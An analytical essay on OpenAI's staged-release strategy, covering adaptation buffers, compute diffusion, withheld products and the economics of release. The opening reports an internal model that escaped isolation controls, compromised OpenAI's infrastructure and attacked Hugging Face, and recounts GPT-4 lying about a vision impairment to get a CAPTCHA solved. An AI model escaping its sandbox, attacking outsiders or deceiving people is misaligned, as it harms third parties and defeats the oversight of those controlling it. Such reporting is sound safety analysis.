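The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models internally. The models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI (2026) published a first statement on 21 July and later worked with two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess what the models had done. In August it reported that the main cause was one highly capable research model, used only internally (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

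The problem appeared before release, when no member of the public had used that model, yet the victim was an outside company. OpenAI's experience with customers did not prevent the attack.

In the weeks before the breach, OpenAI's models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from their test environments, but the company missed several of these warning signs and failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In April 2025, managers overruled testers who had sensed a fault. Both times, OpenAI had useful evidence before the damage and gave it too little weight, and more public releases would not have corrected that.

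Three years earlier, tests before release were much less dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with GPT-4 in March 2023, reports that an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, found early versions ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources on their own. In one exchange that OpenAI published, the model contacted a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get a CAPTCHA solved. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. A test had already led a model to deceive a stranger, but that model could do little more than write to people, whereas one that can find and exploit software flaws by itself can do serious harm during the test.

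The most dangerous behaviour now tends to appear before release, partly because a developer has its strongest models before anyone else does. It may also remove some safeguards to find out what a model can do at its worst, as OpenAI did in the July evaluations. Customers would have used a more restricted version, so the comparison with released models is inexact. The July evaluations are also only one case, and scams and sycophancy still came to light mainly through public use. After release, developers can see how people use a model and how it affects them. They can see what a capable model does when it pursues a task by itself much earlier, and it can already do harm at that stage.

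OpenAI described the internal model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another of its models, so a developer that plans its steps by model size may still be surprised by what a model does. A developer with no close rival would face the same danger, possibly for longer if it kept strong models in testing for months before releasing them.

### The adaptation buffer

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. A society has adapted, on this definition, if the same models in the same number of hands do less damage than they would have done before. This is narrower than the common sense of getting used to something, so widespread use of chatbots doesn't by itself show that a society has adapted.

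Such preparation takes time, and how much there is depends on how quickly a capability spreads. Helen Toner, a policy researcher who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, calls this time an *adaptation buffer*. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* argues that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls fast. A government that wants to follow the frontier can watch a few very large computing clusters. But if it wants to stop novices from ever getting help to engineer smallpox, it has to watch more people each year, because that ability stays dangerous as it becomes cheap. Toner compares this with a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until ordinary soil contained enough and anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion.

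Toner concludes that governments should use the gap between the best models and the widely available ones to prepare, rather than try to contain such abilities forever. For cyberattacks, that could mean helping operators of power grids and water systems improve security. For biology, it could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these as illustrations and says she is not an expert in either field.

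Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why the gap opens and closes. In their model, the performance *p* of an AI system depends on the money *i* that a developer spends on computing for training:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts money into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. f_h improves as chips deliver more computation per dollar, and f_a improves as training methods become more efficient. As a result, the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls, which the researchers call the access effect. A fixed budget also buys better performance each year, which they call the performance effect.

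By their figures, the work that AI chips did per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and better image-recognition methods halved the computing needed for a fixed accuracy about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together these trends cut the cost of a given result by a factor of about 3.6 a year. As a rough example, suppose that a dangerous ability first appears in a model that cost $100 million to train, and that the same rates hold. A company with $10 million to spend could reproduce it after about 22 months, and a small group with $100,000 after about five and a half years. Language models may follow a different curve, but known cases are close to this rate. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year.

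The same improvements also give the company that spends $100 million stronger models, so it can keep its lead while others gain its older abilities. It may be able to use the newer models for defence, for example by finding software flaws before people with weaker models exploit them. Pilz and colleagues warn that this will not work everywhere. A very good model of proteins may still fail to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a worse one.

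Their basic model assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves, and a general release breaks that assumption. Anyone who can pay for access gets the ability at once, subject to the developer's safeguards. If the developer publishes the weights, even people with little money can get the ability without training a model, and the buffer for that ability ends.

OpenAI argues for releasing models so that society can adapt, but general release of a dangerous ability uses up some of the time in which society could adapt safely. Toner thinks the buffer starts earlier, when people can clearly foresee a capability. For example, OpenAI had written that some of its tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. She thinks this was enough to begin work on defences.

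Toner suggests that developers could lengthen the buffer by delaying wide access, and researchers by getting better at forecasting dangerous abilities. A developer with a secure lead could create much of the delay on its own, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it held back its Mythos model to give security teams more time. If it had close competitors, it could delay only its own contribution to the spread. Even a secure leader couldn't delay forever, because falling training costs would eventually let others develop the abilities it was withholding.

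Toner limits her argument to misuse. She is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control, because it has no experience with machines more capable than people. The Hugging Face incident involved this risk on a small scale, and the victim had no buffer because the attack came from the developer's own test. She also doubts that the buffer would suffice if AI advanced fast enough to bring several new threats within a few years. A new technique could also suddenly make models that have already spread much better at hacking.

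### What institutions did after ChatGPT

Many institutions changed their behaviour after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. New York City's public schools blocked it on their networks in January 2023 and dropped the ban that May. In March, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT went offline there until OpenAI added privacy notices and age checks in late April. In May, Samsung barred staff from using generative AI tools on company devices after employees pasted confidential code into ChatGPT.

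Lawmakers were slower. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for developers of the large general models that chatbots run on. The act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later, 32 months after ChatGPT's launch. By then OpenAI had released GPT-4, GPT-4o and several models that reason before they answer. In the United States, President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI included the rules on screening DNA orders that Toner cites as an example to follow. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

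These responses support part of OpenAI's argument, because people reacted to a product they could try after largely ignoring the model behind it. But the schools, the Italian regulator and Samsung were all caught by surprise, and bans and reversals within a few months look more like improvisation than steady adjustment. The American order was revoked within fifteen months, so preparation can also be lost while models improve.

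Adoption is easier to measure than adaptation. ChatGPT reached 500 million weekly users within two and a half years of its launch, but that figure only shows how far it has spread. Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as how society copes with a given level of spread. To measure it, researchers would need to track harm while holding the models and the number of users roughly constant. They might ask whether people lose less money to the same AI-written scam message than they did two years earlier, or whether hospitals now survive cyberattacks that would once have shut them down. Few studies have tried anything like this, and Bernardi and colleagues' framework is conceptual.

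OpenAI's reports offer some clues about what defenders need, but weaker evidence of their progress. In February 2026 the company compared posts from a single batch of AI-generated propaganda. Some received tens of thousands of views and others almost none, probably mainly because some of the accounts that posted them were more popular. In the romance scam, targeted advertising seemed to matter most. If so, platforms would reduce harm more by removing fake accounts and vetting advertisers, which they could have worked on before ChatGPT existed, than by detecting AI-written text.

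### Does releasing shorten the time?

The argument so far treats the pace of AI development as fixed, but as Mowshowitz objects, a release can speed it up. OpenAI raised the same concern in its GPT-4 system card, where it described *acceleration risk*, the danger that a race between developers would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner. It gave this as one reason for spending six months on safety work before the launch.

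To study the risk, OpenAI recruited forecasters with strong records in competitive forecasting. It asked them how choices about the launch, such as its timing, its publicity and the way OpenAI sold access, would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. The forecasters predicted that several measures would reduce acceleration, including waiting another six months and publicising GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3.

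OpenAI launched GPT-4 without the further six-month delay, so nobody can check the prediction. OpenAI also cautioned that its approach to forecasting acceleration was experimental, and it gave no figures in its summary for the size of either effect. The prediction is still telling evidence, because OpenAI commissioned and published it even though it did not favour the company's own schedule.

OpenAI was less hopeful about keeping publicity quiet. It had learned from recent launches that this does little when people can easily try a new ability. The more a product raises public awareness of AI, the harder it is to keep competitors from noticing.

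If a release speeds up development, society becomes more aware of the technology but has less time to prepare. Whether that is a good exchange depends on what society has to do. Schools needed to see students using ChatGPT before they could write sensible rules, and New York's schools reversed course in four months. Passing laws, developing vaccines and replacing the software in power stations take years, but this work can often begin after a credible warning, without waiting for a release. Gradual release helps most with quick adjustments and may hurt slow ones, which include most of the defences against the most serious misuse.

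Secrecy about methods weakens the race effect somewhat. OpenAI published the architecture and training details of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4, so rivals could see from GPT-4 what was possible without learning how OpenAI had done it. Pilz and colleagues observed that new techniques were spreading between leading developers mainly through leaks, staff who changed jobs and independent discovery.

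That knowledge may be enough to bring them into the market. OpenAI's analysts expected GPT-4 to affect other countries mostly by increasing demand for competing products there.

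## Is the doctrine a safety argument or a commercial one?

Each release brings OpenAI subscribers and investors, and users' ratings help it train the next version, so it would have good reason to release models often even if doing so made nobody safer. Critics find it suspicious that the approach OpenAI considers safest is also so good for its business.

### The critics' case

At OpenAI's developer conference, Altman called "gradual iterative deployment" the best way to address AI's safety challenges. Moti Mizrahi, a philosophy professor at the Florida Institute of Technology, criticized the phrase in late 2023 in The Hill's *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*. He argued that releasing a product again and again does nothing to fix it. He imagined a drug company announcing the same policy for a medicine with known safety problems and urging people to start taking it to get a feel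 for the future. No one would take that seriously, he wrote, because drug companies must make a case for safety before selling to the general public. He wanted AI companies to carry the same burden of proof and to test their products first on informed volunteers.

His comparison supports gradual release more than he acknowledges. Drug trials also go in phases, and researchers keep studying a drug after approval. The important differences are that patients consent and that a regulator decides whether the drug goes on sale. OpenAI makes the release decision itself, and most of its users don't think of themselves as test subjects. OpenAI can fairly answer that a trial tests a drug for particular conditions, whereas people use ChatGPT for almost anything, including things no trial designer would think of.

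The critics have a stronger case when they ask what would make OpenAI stop. When Altman gave his speech, the company had published no rule linking a model's capabilities to the decision to deploy it. The first version of its safety framework appeared weeks later, in December 2023, but the framework relies mainly on tests before release. OpenAI has published no similar threshold for what it learns afterwards, such as an amount of fraud that would make it withdraw a model or postpone the next one. It also writes the framework and judges the results, and since 2025 it has reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If no finding from deployment would count as a reason to stop, OpenAI can describe any release as a step in learning.

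Jan Leike led OpenAI's work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, until he resigned in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). He and Ilya Sutskever had also led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in 2023 to prepare for AI that might be too capable to control. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20 per cent of its computing resources, according to the legal and policy site Lawfare, but Leike said it had been "struggling for compute". The company dissolved the team almost as soon as both men had left.

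Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns* covers the company's defence of its safety practices and Altman's reply, in which he thanked Leike for his work and agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month, but he had already put his complaint in writing. It was about priorities and computing power, and he did not attack gradual release. A company could be right that small steps are safer and still neglect the research that ought to accompany them. His complaint is still relevant to gradual release, because learning from one release in time to change the next takes staff and computing power that are also needed for products.

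Mowshowitz adds that a release can change the company that makes it. In his 2025 critique, he lists helping to turn OpenAI into a product company among ChatGPT's main effects. He also warns that if developers get used to releasing models as soon as they are ready, the habit will influence rivals' decisions too. On this view, OpenAI could have begun with a sincere safety argument for gradual release and later come to depend on gradual release commercially.

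*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a way for outsiders to judge what a developer intends. They can look for *costly signals*, statements or actions that would harm the sender if it failed to keep its word. A company can bind itself with a public commitment, or sink money into testing facilities at the start. It can commit to later costs, such as years of letting others verify its conduct. Or it can pay upfront for something that may earn the money back, such as research into more interpretable models.

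*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 paper co-written by Helen Toner, argues in a case study on language models that GPT-4's system card was well received by researchers but did less to convince a wider audience that OpenAI was committed to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. The paper contrasts this with Anthropic's decision to delay its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. It interprets the delay as a sign that Anthropic was willing to avoid the corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. Toner was on OpenAI's board when the paper came out, and the *New York Times* reported that Altman complained to her about it.

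The comparison is slightly unfair to OpenAI, which had less reason to publish a long safety assessment for ChatGPT because customers were already using similar models. But the paper's method is sound, because a developer's sacrifices are better evidence of its priorities than its publications.

### The defence

OpenAI's commercial motive does not refute its argument for gradual release. Whether small changes are easier to absorb than large ones depends on how societies adjust, not on OpenAI's motive. People with no models to sell can agree with OpenAI, as Mowshowitz does for present models.

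OpenAI's motives matter more when outsiders can't check its reasoning, as with its internal models and most of its exit clauses. In those cases people have to trust its judgement, so they can reasonably give that judgement less weight if a different answer would cost the company billions.

The order of events partly supports OpenAI. It gave much the same reasons for the staged release of GPT-2, before it had a language model to sell. The name "iterative deployment" came later, along with the products, but OpenAI did not invent the idea to justify them.

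OpenAI didn't hide the commercial motive either. When it launched its API in June 2020, the first reason it gave for selling access instead of publishing the weights was that the income would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. It also wrote that an API would make it easier to respond to misuse. A developer without income can't afford to train frontier models, so it can't study their faults directly.

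Leike's experience shows the weakness of this argument, because income pays for safety research only if managers choose to spend it that way. OpenAI promised the Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years, so the company could fall behind early without clearly breaking its word. Days after Leike left, *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and that the team's allocation had never come close to a fifth.

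A decision can also serve both safety and profit. Hosting its own models helps OpenAI with both, and so did withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o, which had harmed some users and embarrassed the company.

### When the two motives conflict

If safety and revenue both favour an action, the action tells outsiders very little about which of them moved the company. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this precise:

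odds after = odds before × P(decision | safety) / P(decision | revenue)

A release decision is evidence about whether safety or revenue mainly drives OpenAI's releases only if a company driven by one would have been more likely to make it than a company driven by the other. Either kind of company would probably have launched ChatGPT, so the launch should change hardly anyone's mind. But if a safety-driven company would withhold a certain risky product 60 per cent of the time and a revenue-driven one 30 per cent, a decision to withhold it would double the odds in favour of safety. Someone who began undecided should then think safety twice as likely as revenue to be the main motive.

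Those percentages are invented, and the formula can't supply better ones, but it does show why small sacrifices are weak evidence of a safety motive. A revenue-driven company also makes small sacrifices to protect its reputation, so the two probabilities are close. OpenAI's safety and commercial motives were in tension over two products it held back, a voice-cloning tool and a watermark for text.

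### The voice-cloning tool

Voice Engine, which OpenAI built in late 2022, can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the company used it from September 2023 for ChatGPT's spoken replies, and from November for a service that reads text aloud in six preset voices made with professional actors. OpenAI held back the ability to copy any voice a customer chose.

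OpenAI announced in March 2024 that a few partners had been testing custom voices, but that it would not release them widely yet. *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (OpenAI, 2024) cites the serious risks of imitating people's voices, especially in an election year. The partners had to get each speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. Before any wide release, OpenAI wanted a way to check that speakers were knowingly taking part, and a list of prominent people whose voices the system would refuse to copy. It also urged banks to stop using voices to identify customers.

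Holding the tool back also had a downside for the public, because a general release would have let more patients benefit sooner. Doctors at a hospital group in the test used it to restore the speech of a young patient with a brain tumour, working from a video she had recorded for a school project.

Customers were also willing to pay for voice cloning. Investors valued the start-up ElevenLabs at $1.1 billion in January 2024 and at $3.3 billion a year later, according to the magazine Entrepreneur. OpenAI could have justified competing on the grounds that anyone could already buy the technology elsewhere, which is similar to the reasoning it used in 2019 when it published a larger version of GPT-2. This time it restricted the tool, and a year after the preview it had still not released it to the public. OpenAI also limited GPT-4o, its next main model, to preset voices.

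The decision supports the safety reading only moderately. OpenAI still earned money from the engine by selling the preset voices, so it gave up only part of the market. It was also protecting its reputation. In January 2024, a robocall imitating President Biden's voice had told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the state's primary, and a large company would not want to be linked to another such call.

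The case also weakens one of OpenAI's arguments. In the summer of 2023, the company began showing the prototype to senior policymakers to help them understand the risks, and it described this as part of its iterative deployment framework. It wrote that people should know where the technology was heading "whether we ultimately deploy it widely ourselves or not". So OpenAI believed that a demonstration and a warning could help society begin to adapt to voice cloning without a general release.

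### The text watermark

A text watermark is a pattern that software adds to a model's choice of words. A model usually has several suitable options for the next word. The software slightly favors some of them according to a hidden rule, in a way readers don't notice. A detector that knows the rule can measure whether a passage follows it more often than it would by chance.

In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had built a watermarking system for ChatGPT but had not released it. Staff had debated the project for about two years, and the tool had been ready for about a year. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes a person familiar with the matter as saying that release was "just a matter of pressing a button".

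According to the *Journal* (quoted in Willison, 2024), a survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023 found that people worldwide favoured a detection tool by four to one. ChatGPT users, whom OpenAI also surveyed, were less keen. Digital Trends reported that 69 per cent thought a detector would lead to false accusations of cheating and 30 per cent said they would drop the chatbot. The *Journal* reported the second finding more mildly, with nearly 30 per cent saying they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival did not. The Decoder (2024) concluded that OpenAI was probably reluctant because of concern for its business model.

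OpenAI gave different reasons on the day the story appeared, in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It said the watermark was highly accurate and could survive local changes such as paraphrasing, but that anyone could defeat it by translating the text or having another model reword it. OpenAI also feared that it would stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI to help them write. Even a low rate of false alarms would produce many errors at scale. If a detector wrongly flagged one essay in 10,000 and teachers checked ten million essays, they would wrongly suspect 1,000 students.

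OpenAI had learned about false alarms from another detector, released in January 2023, which guessed from a text's features whether an AI had written it. According to Digital Trends, the tool identified only 26 per cent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human writing. OpenAI withdrew it within months, which is how iterative deployment should work when a release reveals a serious flaw.

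OpenAI's treatment of images casts doubt on the idea that technical weakness decided the matter. In early 2024 it began adding signed origin information to images made with its tools, although it admitted that people could remove this information. The table shows how it later treated other kinds of content.

| Content | Mark | When | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Signed information about origin | Early 2024 | No regional limit |
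| Images | SynthID, Google's invisible watermark | May 2026 | No regional limit |
| Audio | SynthID | July 2026 | No regional limit |
| Text | textGrain, OpenAI's own watermark | Announced October 2026 | On by default only in the European Union |

On 5 October 2026, OpenAI updated *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) to say that it was extending this work to text in the EU to comply with the AI Act. Since August 2026, the act has also required machine-readable marks on images and audio. OpenAI may therefore have added the May and July marks in anticipation of the law, and only the 2024 step was clearly voluntary. But OpenAI also marked images and audio in the United States, where European law doesn't require it. It did not mark text there, and its own users had objected to marking text.

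OpenAI still has technical grounds for caution. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* reports that detection succeeds only about 80 per cent of the time on shorter passages, and Southern's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026) reports that editing can weaken the mark. For now, OpenAI will give the detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations, which should prevent teachers from using it to wrongly accuse students.

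OpenAI could have tested the watermark with a few dozen researchers in 2024, a small, reversible step that would have shown how it performed in real use. The company recommends this approach for models that can do far more damage, but it debated the watermark for two years and then waited for a legal requirement. The case favours the commercial reading, though the worry about false accusations was reasonable and many users shared it.

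Rivals have since handled the same law differently. Anthropic announced in early August 2026 that it would watermark text from all its new models worldwide, according to *OpenAI is adding watermarks to ChatGPT text in the EU* (The Indian Express). InfoQ (2026) reports that the mark covers Anthropic's API and partner cloud services as well as its own website, and that Google has built its SynthID watermark into the systems behind Gemini. Anthropic risked less than OpenAI would have, because it sells more to businesses and programmers than to students. But a ChatGPT user who objects to watermarks now has fewer major rivals to switch to, so the fear of losing users is a weaker excuse than it was in 2023.

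If OpenAI's decision to keep voice cloning from the public doubles the odds that safety drives the company, and its decision to leave ChatGPT's text without a watermark halves them, someone who started undecided ends up undecided. But a company that accepts small losses for safety and avoids losses to its main product would have made both decisions. Outsiders would then do better to ask how much revenue OpenAI will give up for safety than whether it is sincere.

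### What a sincere developer would do differently

A developer that released models mainly to learn from them and help society adapt would behave much like one that released them for money, except in a few decisions that outsiders can observe.

| Decision | Released for learning and adaptation | Released for revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the first release | Enough users to reveal problems, then more | As many as the developer can serve |
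| Time between releases | Longer after an unpleasant surprise | Set by demand and rivals' launches |
| Conditions for stopping | Published in advance | Left open |
| Safety features that users dislike | Early trials | Delay until the law or rivals require them |
| Embarrassing findings | Published unprompted | Published once they become news |

The number of users needed to find a problem is the easiest part to estimate. If a problem affects a share *p* of users, the chance that at least one of *n* users meets it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which reaches 95 per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*. A developer would therefore need around 300,000 users for a problem that affects one person in 100,000, and around 30 million for one that affects one in ten million. In practice it would need more, because users don't report everything and staff may not recognise the problems they see. Even so, a developer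 interested only in learning would rarely need to start with hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI can answer that wide access also spreads benefits and helps society adapt, but that does not explain why it sent the faulty GPT-4o update to everyone within two days.

OpenAI's record on timing is mixed. It spent months preparing GPT-4 for release but did not delay it further, an option its forecasters had studied. It has done better at disclosing embarrassing findings. No law required it to publish its reports on how scammers and propagandists use its product. Its detailed account of sycophancy, however, followed days of public complaints.

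Altman's position on stopping has moved towards Mizrahi's. In September 2026 he said that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model unless it can make a credible case that people can control and monitor the model and that it follows human intentions, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Mizrahi wanted, and is the reverse of what Brundage had feared. The interview came after OpenAI had paused some training runs, and later that month the company shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Those decisions probably cost it far more than keeping Voice Engine from the public.

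## What would a developer with no close rival gain or lose by releasing?

A developer with a finished model can sell access to it, which brings in money and shows the developer how people use it. Or it can keep the model to itself and use the computer chips that would have served customers for its own work, including research on the next model. OpenAI has usually faced this choice with competitors close behind, so its record is poor evidence of what it would do without them. Listing the gains and losses of each option helps show which depend on rivals.

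### Releasing against holding

Suppose the developer measures its gains and losses over the period between finishing one model and finishing the next. Releasing brings new sales and lessons from users. It also causes harm, which the developer counts as far as it cares about the victims or has to pay for the damage, and it helps imitators, who learn what is possible and can train models on the released model's answers. Holding the model back frees computing power for internal deployment, but customers who want a better model may leave for a rival that sells one.

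The numbers in this table are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| | Close rivals | Secure lead | Secure lead, internal use worth little |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sales | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Learning | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harm | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Help to imitators | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total if it releases | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Computing freed for internal use | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Customers lost to rivals | −5 | 0 | 0 |
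| Total if it holds | −1 | 4 | 1 |
| Better choice | Release | Hold | Release |

With close rivals, the developer gets 6 by releasing and −1 by holding, so it releases. With a secure lead, new sales fall to 4, because many buyers of the new model would otherwise have kept paying for the developer's older one. Imitators cannot catch up in time to matter, and customers have nowhere better to go. The developer now gets 2 by releasing and 4 by holding, so it holds. But if its own use of the chips is worth only 1, it releases even with a secure lead.

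In general, the developer releases when

S + L + C > V + D + I

where S is new sales, L is learning, C is the customers it would lose by holding, V is the value of the freed computing, D is harm and I is help to imitators. With a secure lead, C and I drop out, leaving S + L > V + D.

In the secure-lead case, the developer would release if learning were worth more than 3 instead of 1, if new sales were above 6, or if harm were below 1, with the other values unchanged. A secure leader that cared less about harm would therefore be more likely to release, so outsiders can't treat a release as a sign of concern for safety.

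The sum leaves out the benefit of helping society adapt, because that benefit goes mostly to people other than the developer. A developer that believed OpenAI's arguments would include it. If that developer valued adaptation and learning together at more than 3, it would release even with a secure lead, although it would earn more by not releasing.

### Rivals push both ways

The advantage of releasing falls from 7 points with close rivals to −2 with a secure lead. Lower new sales reduce it by 6 points, and the end of the threat to existing customers reduces it by 5. The developer also no longer has to worry about helping imitators, which adds back 2.

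Competition therefore pushes a developer to release, because customers can leave for rivals, but also to hold back, because rivals can copy what it releases. Which push is stronger depends on the product. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that rivals can copy a model cheaply from its answers. Releasing brings only 5 in new sales and still gains 1 from learning, but it loses 6 by helping imitators and still loses 3 through harm, for a total of −3. Holding frees computing worth only 1 and loses 3 in customers, for a total of −2, so the developer holds. If its rivals vanish and new sales are 4, it gets 2 by releasing and 1 by holding, so it releases.

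Removing rivals can lead the developer to release or to hold, because their presence made it release in the table and hold here. Economists have studied most of these terms separately, and their work helps show which numbers are plausible.

### Why a monopolist gains less from a better product

The argument about the fall in new sales comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow. In *Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), he compared what an invention is worth to a monopolist with what it is worth to an inventor who sells it to a competitive industry.

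Suppose customers buy 100 − p units of a product at price p, and each unit costs 60 to make. A monopolist does best by charging 80, which sells 20 units and earns 400. If it invents a process that cuts the unit cost to 10, it does best by charging 55, which sells 45 units and earns 2,025. The invention raises its profit by only 1,625, because it was already earning 400. In a competitive industry, the price before the invention would have been 60 and no firm would have made a profit. An inventor could then license the process for 45 a unit, which would bring the price to 55, and earn the full 2,025.

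The ranking is the same for a smaller improvement. If the process cut the cost only to 50, it would be worth 225 to the monopolist and 400 to the inventor, because a monopolist sells fewer units than a competitive industry and so saves money on fewer of them. Arrow called existing monopoly profit "a strong disincentive to further innovation". Economists now call this disincentive the *replacement effect*, a term that Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, credits to Jean Tirole.

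Arrow was writing about whether research is worth its cost, but a developer deciding whether to release a model has already paid to train it. In both examples, the monopolist still gains something by using its invention. The replacement effect can therefore shrink the gain from release, but it can't by itself make a company withhold a finished model. In the table, the secure leader would still gain 4 in new sales. To withhold the model, a company would also need a better use for the chips or a reason to fear the harm from release.

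A secure lead also falls short of monopoly as he defined it, because he assumed that only the monopolist could invent. If new firms could end a company's temporary monopoly with their own inventions, he counted its position as closer to competition. A secure lead is temporary too, so a developer that plans several models ahead will worry about its customers sooner than a true monopolist would.

A new AI model also differs from a cheaper production method because the developer can sell it alongside the old model. Chen and Schwartz (2010), in *Product Innovation Incentives*, showed that this can reverse Arrow's ranking. A monopolist that adds a product loses some sales of its old one, but it can set both prices together, while an entrant that sells only the new product has to compete with the old one on price. In their main model, where customers differ in taste, the monopolist gains more than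 the entrant whenever the new product is of higher quality.

The result is less favourable to the monopolist when everyone agrees which product is better and customers differ only in what they will pay. For this case, Chen and Schwartz cite a 1998 paper by Shane Greenstein and Garey Ramey, in which an entrant competing with the old monopolist has more to gain. Gilbert cites the same paper for conditions under which the monopolist gains more. Chen and Schwartz point out that small changes in assumptions about what customers want can reverse some of these comparisons.

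AI models are probably closer to the second situation, since a new model usually does the same tasks better. Gilbert concludes that competition is more likely to give the stronger incentive when rivalry over the old product is intense and the new one makes it obsolete. But a developer can often keep selling an older or smaller model as a cheap option, so the new one does not fully replace it. A fall in new sales from 10 to 4 is therefore plausible but not certain. If new sales fell only to 7, the secure leader in the table would release.

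### What a threatened leader would lose

Arrow's monopolist faced no risk that another firm would invent the new product first. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery included that risk in a 1982 model, in which a monopolist and an entrant compete for a patent and whoever spends more wins it.

Suppose the monopolist earns 10 a year from its old product and would earn 12 if it owned the new one too. If the entrant got the new product instead, the entrant would earn 5 and the monopolist's profit would fall to 3. The entrant would pay up to 5 for the patent, and the monopolist would pay up to 9, the difference between 12 and 3. The monopolist outbids the entrant because a single owner of both products earns 12, more than the 8 that two competing firms would earn between them. Economists call this gap the *efficiency effect*, though only the sellers benefit.

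A monopolist facing no threat of entry would pay only 2 for the same patent. Chen and Schwartz show that a threatened monopolist would pay more by exactly the profit the entrant would have taken, which is 7 here. That profit is the "customers lost to rivals" term in the release comparison, and it can be much larger than the gain from the new product.

The threat of entry pushes an AI developer towards release more directly than it pushes a patent holder. A monopolist that wins a patent can keep rivals out even if it never sells the new product. An AI developer can't patent the ability to write good software or summarise a contract, so keeping its model private doesn't stop a competitor from building a similar one. To keep its customers, it has to give them something better, which means releasing.

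Gilbert and Newbery also assumed that the bigger spender is certain to win. Jennifer Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, replied that when success is uncertain, the incumbent will patent the innovation less than half the time. It invests less than the entrant because it keeps earning its old profit until someone succeeds. Gilbert accepts this for inventions that make the old product obsolete, but says it may not hold where the old product remains a close substitute.

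Chen and Schwartz suggest a rough formula that covers all these cases. Let p be the chance that the entrant will also fail if the monopolist does nothing. With the same numbers, the new product is worth

12 − [10p + 3(1 − p)]

to the monopolist. If the entrant is sure to succeed, p is 0 and the product is worth 9. If the entrant is sure to fail, p is 1 and it is worth 2. At even odds it is worth 5.5. The security of a lead is thus a matter of degree, and so is the pressure to act.

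Similar arithmetic applies to the release decision. In the table, releasing beats holding by 7 points with close rivals and loses by 2 with a secure lead. Suppose a developer must choose now and thinks there is a probability q that it has a close rival. It should release if

7q − 2(1 − q) > 0

which is true when q is above 2/9, or about 22 per cent. With these numbers, a developer that was three-quarters sure of its lead would still release. It would have to be almost 80 per cent sure to hold, and developers can rarely be that sure about rivals' unreleased models.

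A developer could withhold a model even at lower odds of staying without a rival if it could launch quickly once one appeared. It would then lose few customers by waiting, and could use the chips for its own work in the meantime. It would need to have finished safety testing and have enough chips ready to serve the public, so a company that wants to withhold a model without risk has to do much of the work of releasing it.

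Whether the lead lasts also depends on what the leader does. Gilbert describes patent races in which a follower that falls far enough behind gives up, and the leader carries on as if it had no rivals. He compares the leader to the front boat in a sailing race, which only has to make sure that nobody can overtake it. But that result requires progress to be fairly predictable. In simulations by the economist Ulrich Doraszelski, which Gilbert also describes, a leader may ease off and rely on its accumulated knowledge while a follower spends more and closes the gap. An AI developer that relaxed in this way might lose its secure lead before it noticed.

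### How a lead affects caution

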